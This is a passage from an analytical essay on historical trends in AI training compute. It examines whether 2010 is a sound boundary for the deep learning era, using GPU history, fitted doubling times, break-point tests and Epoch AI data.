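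On the whole, the systems of 1960 to 1986 support Moravec's version better than a steady trend. They are less useful for testing his explanation, which was mainly a lack of money, because researchers who wanted more compute but couldn't afford it would have left the same flat record as researchers who didn't want it. In his reply to Hanson, Moravec conceded that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and others had thought more power unnecessary. Hanson also pointed out that many researchers had deliberately chosen problems they believed depended on how much a program knew rather than how fast it ran. Between the end of 1966 and the Neocognitron in 1980, Epoch AI has a compute figure for only one system, a 1975 network called the Cognitron, so finding a single large training run from the 1970s would considerably weaken the case for a flat stretch.

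## Why the era ends in 2010, and whether the division holds

Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on when researchers took up deep learning, rather than deriving it from their compute figures. They then checked that a 2012 boundary would give similar growth rates. Growth almost certainly sped up around that time, but it is much less certain that it did so in 2010, or at any single date.

### The case for 2010

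In an appendix on when deep learning began, Sevilla and colleagues say that the usual starting point, AlexNet in 2012, is open to reasonable debate and that 2010 probably fits the evidence best. People associate AlexNet with its large size, its training on GPUs and its wide lead over older methods, but some earlier systems already had these features.

The GPU-trained belief network of 2009 had 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet's 60 million. From 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, built networks with up to nine hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), compared with eight in AlexNet by the appendix's count. The appendix also lists the Viola–Jones face detector of 2001 among the large early models, but the detector is a weak example because it isn't a neural network.

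Researchers were also using GPUs before 2010. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard explained in 2005 how GPUs could help with machine learning, and Chellapilla, Puri and Simard trained convolutional networks on them in 2006. On performance, Cireşan's networks of 2010 and 2011 substantially improved on the best results for MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digit recognition. In 2010 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues built a language model that beat all its competitors on a task using text from the Wall Street Journal.

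In 2009, Deng, Yu and Hinton held a workshop on speech recognition that suggested the field would need deep networks. By 2012, four leading speech laboratories had published a shared view that deep learning would bring major advances. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists a Microsoft speech system from 2011 alongside AlexNet as an early success.

These examples show that AlexNet was not the first system of its kind. They are less helpful for choosing 2010 as the end of the era, since they run from 2001 to 2012. One could instead choose 2006 based on first uses, or 2012 based on wide adoption.

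The spread of a method also need not coincide with a change in how fast compute grew. IDSIA entered a traffic sign competition in 2011 and beat competitors who used traditional techniques, but Epoch AI estimates that training a traffic sign system from that year took 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP, about as much as training the belief network of 2009.

### Whether GPUs were common before 2012

One stated reason for choosing 2010 is that training large models on GPUs was "already common at the time". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 2018 remark that GPU use was uncommon before 2012. Both could be true if the few researchers with very large models mostly used GPUs and most others did not. A yearly count of machine learning papers that report GPU training, from 2005 to 2013, would help settle this, especially if it counted the largest models separately.

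The evidence is partial but favours OpenAI. NVIDIA, which makes GPUs, counted the ImageNet competition entries that used them each year, and describes their use there as widespread since 2012. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes a Google system from 2012 that learned to recognise cats using 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Epoch AI lists what appears to be the Google system at 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP and AlexNet at 4.7 × 10^17, so at least one of the largest training runs of 2012 did not use GPUs.

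The arrival of GPUs explains a jump in compute better than it explains a lasting change in the growth rate. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) places the turning point at the move to GPUs, which made training 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. A 35-fold gain equals about nine years of growth at the early rate but less than two and a half years at the later one. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) gives a speed-up of 50 times or more, but even a 50-fold gain equals less than three years of growth at the later rate. Fast growth lasted much longer than that, so most of it must have had other causes, such as more chips and bigger budgets.

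### Moving the boundary

Sevilla and colleagues repeated their fits with the boundary moved from the start of 2010 to the start of 2012:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Fitted compute next to the boundary (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2 to 31.3 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6 to 25.0 | 3 × 10^15 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 | 1 × 10^15 |
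| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 | 1 × 10^17 |

Ending the early era in 2012 instead of 2010 moves only seven systems and has little effect on the growth rates. The early doubling time shortens by less than two months, and the later one hardly changes.

This does not show that growth changed sharply at either date. If growth had sped up gradually between 2005 and 2015, it would still have been slower before each date than after it. Sevilla and colleagues saw "no noticeable discontinuities" in the transition.

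The levels of the lines give some support to 2010. With a 2010 boundary, the later line starts about five times higher than the early line ends, which is a small gap for such scattered data. With a 2012 boundary, the gap is about 30-fold. By a rough calculation, the early and later lines would cross in about 2009 with either boundary. However, 19 scattered systems cannot fix the early line's level much more precisely than to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size in either direction would move the crossing by about two years.

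The fits to record-setting systems look more like a jump. The doubling time falls from 19.9 months to 7.2, and the later line starts about 200 times higher than where the early one ends. But the later line is fitted to only seven systems, so one unusual system can easily produce a gap of that size.

A boundary is hard to see in the data for 2010. Epoch AI now has compute figures for five notable models from that year, ranging from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, and none would look out of place in the early era. Four of them used less than eight times the 2 × 10^14 FLOP at the end of the early trend line. The fifth, Mikolov's language model, used about 270 times that amount, but Samuel's checkers program used nearly 800 times the trend value in 1959.

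The next few years are nearly as erratic. Median training compute rises from 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP in 2010 to about 3 × 10^17 in 2012, far faster than a six-month doubling time implies, then falls to about 8 × 10^16 in 2013. No system from 2010 to 2012 used as much compute as the larger of Google's two 2007 language models, though that model may not belong in the record.

### Estimating the date from the data

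Statistical methods can estimate a break point from the data, so it need not be chosen in advance. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems choose experiments, uses one called a Chow scan on a different series. For each possible date, the scan fits one line to the points before it and another to the points after, then measures how much better the two lines fit than a single line. The date with the largest improvement is the estimated break. In that study, the doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it. The study calculated an interval for the later figure with a bootstrap, re-estimating the break date in each sample.

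Doing the same for training compute would give both a date and a range of plausible dates. But a scan always produces a best date, even when the data follow a smooth curve, and the usual significance thresholds are too lenient when the analyst has searched through many dates.

Epoch AI ran a similar search in *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), but only on data from 2010 onwards. It compared steady exponential growth with three alternatives: a sudden change in the growth rate, a sudden jump in level, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. None of the alternatives was reliably better for notable models. If a change in the growth rate is assumed, its estimated date is December 2018, with a 90% interval from November 2013 to October 2023.

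That interval is probably so wide because there was no clear break. The change around 2010 is much larger, so the data should give it a more precise date, but a search that begins in 2010 cannot test this.

### Gradual acceleration

In the same study, Epoch AI noted that the contrast between growth before and after 2010 might reflect smooth acceleration over the whole period, in which case two straight lines would only roughly approximate a single curve. The early record gives this some support. Training compute barely grew from 1960 to 1986 and then rose quickly, so the growth rate was already changing more than twenty years before 2010.

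The simplest curves don't fit well, however. Between 1981 and 2016, the midpoints of the two fitted lines, compute rose by about 9.5 orders of magnitude. If the growth rate had climbed steadily from its early value of 0.17 orders of magnitude per year to its later value of 0.65, it would have averaged 0.41:

0.41 × 35 years ≈ 14 orders of magnitude

That is far too much. A hyperbolic curve with the same two growth rates comes closer, at about 11 orders of magnitude, but it implies that compute was growing about 35-fold a year by early 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 is 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

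These are rough calculations from two fitted lines, and a direct fit to all the systems might find a smooth curve that does better. Still, they suggest that most of the speed-up came late and that growth then settled at a fairly constant rate. The midpoint of the change has to be around 2008 or 2009 to match the total rise, but the change could have been sudden or taken ten years or more.

### Tentative eras and hindsight

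Sevilla and colleagues "tentatively frame" the record as three eras, and in their online summary they call the division one of the paper's more speculative contributions. Most of this caution concerns the Large-Scale Era. They chose the large-scale systems by eye, then looked for a statistical threshold that would reproduce the choice, and they are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular systems. The contrast between slow early growth and fast later growth is much more certain, because doubling times of 17 to 29 months and 4 to 9 months don't come close to overlapping.

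Another complaint is that the name "Pre Deep Learning Era" defines nearly six decades by what came after them. Some of the era's systems, such as the Neocognitron and LeNet-5, were early versions of the networks that later succeeded. According to *The Hardware Lottery*, most of the algorithmic components of deep learning existed for decades before hardware made them useful.

Hindsight probably also affects the case for 2010, since people remember the results of Cireşan and Mikolov partly because deep learning later became the dominant approach. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) mentions that Kussul and Baidyk passed 99% accuracy in handwriting recognition eight years before AlexNet, but people do not usually date the start of the deep learning era to 2004.

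Setting the boundary in retrospect has little effect on the growth rates, which are nearly the same with either boundary. It matters more for the claim that deep learning caused the speed-up. Sevilla and colleagues used the adoption of deep learning to set the date, so the change of era at that date is not independent evidence for that claim.

### The division since 2022

Epoch AI has largely dropped the Large-Scale Era from its analysis. In 2022, it defined large-scale systems as those with unusually high compute for their time, and found that their compute doubled about every 10 months. Its 2024 study looked instead at frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Their compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018 to a factor of about 4.2 a year. Epoch AI's database now uses "large-scale"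 for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Epoch AI tentatively suggests one possible reason for the slowdown. Until about 2018, experiments may have been small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. If so, some of the fast growth after 2010 was catching up, which was possible because training compute had grown slowly in the early era.

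A large revision to the compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero also weakens the case for a separate third era. Epoch AI now puts it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, more than 200 times lower than the estimates in use in 2018 and 2022, though the new figure may leave out the self-play games that produced the training data. On current figures, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compared with the 300,000-fold growth that OpenAI reported. Because AlphaGo Zero was one of the first large-scale systems, a lower figure for it would also raise the estimated growth rate of that group.

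The 2010 boundary has lasted better, though mostly as a convention. Epoch AI later used only models from after 2010, to focus on recent trends. Across 428 notable models, it found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.7 a year, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 5.2, although its headline figure is 4.4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020.

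Other writers have mostly kept the 2010 date. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that compute doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled about every six months since. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) also begins in 2010 but calls the choice arbitrary, made because that was the first year for which it had figures for all three of compute, training time and dataset size. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) keeps the older date and credits AlexNet with establishing GPUs as essential hardware for deep learning.

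As of December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated the date of the break from the data, or to have carefully refitted the trend before 2010 using the larger set of systems now available. The closest is a chart in *Epoch Data on AI Models*, DataHub's copy of the database. It shows training compute growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year before 2010, close to the 2022 paper's 1.48, and by 3.8 a year from 2010 to 2022.

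The chart adds little support for the division, because whoever made it typed in the end points of the lines by hand. Both lines meet in 2010 at 10^17 FLOP, which is higher than every 2010 entry in Epoch AI's table. The line after 2010 is labeled as growing 3.8 times a year, but it rises by only about 2.5 times a year.
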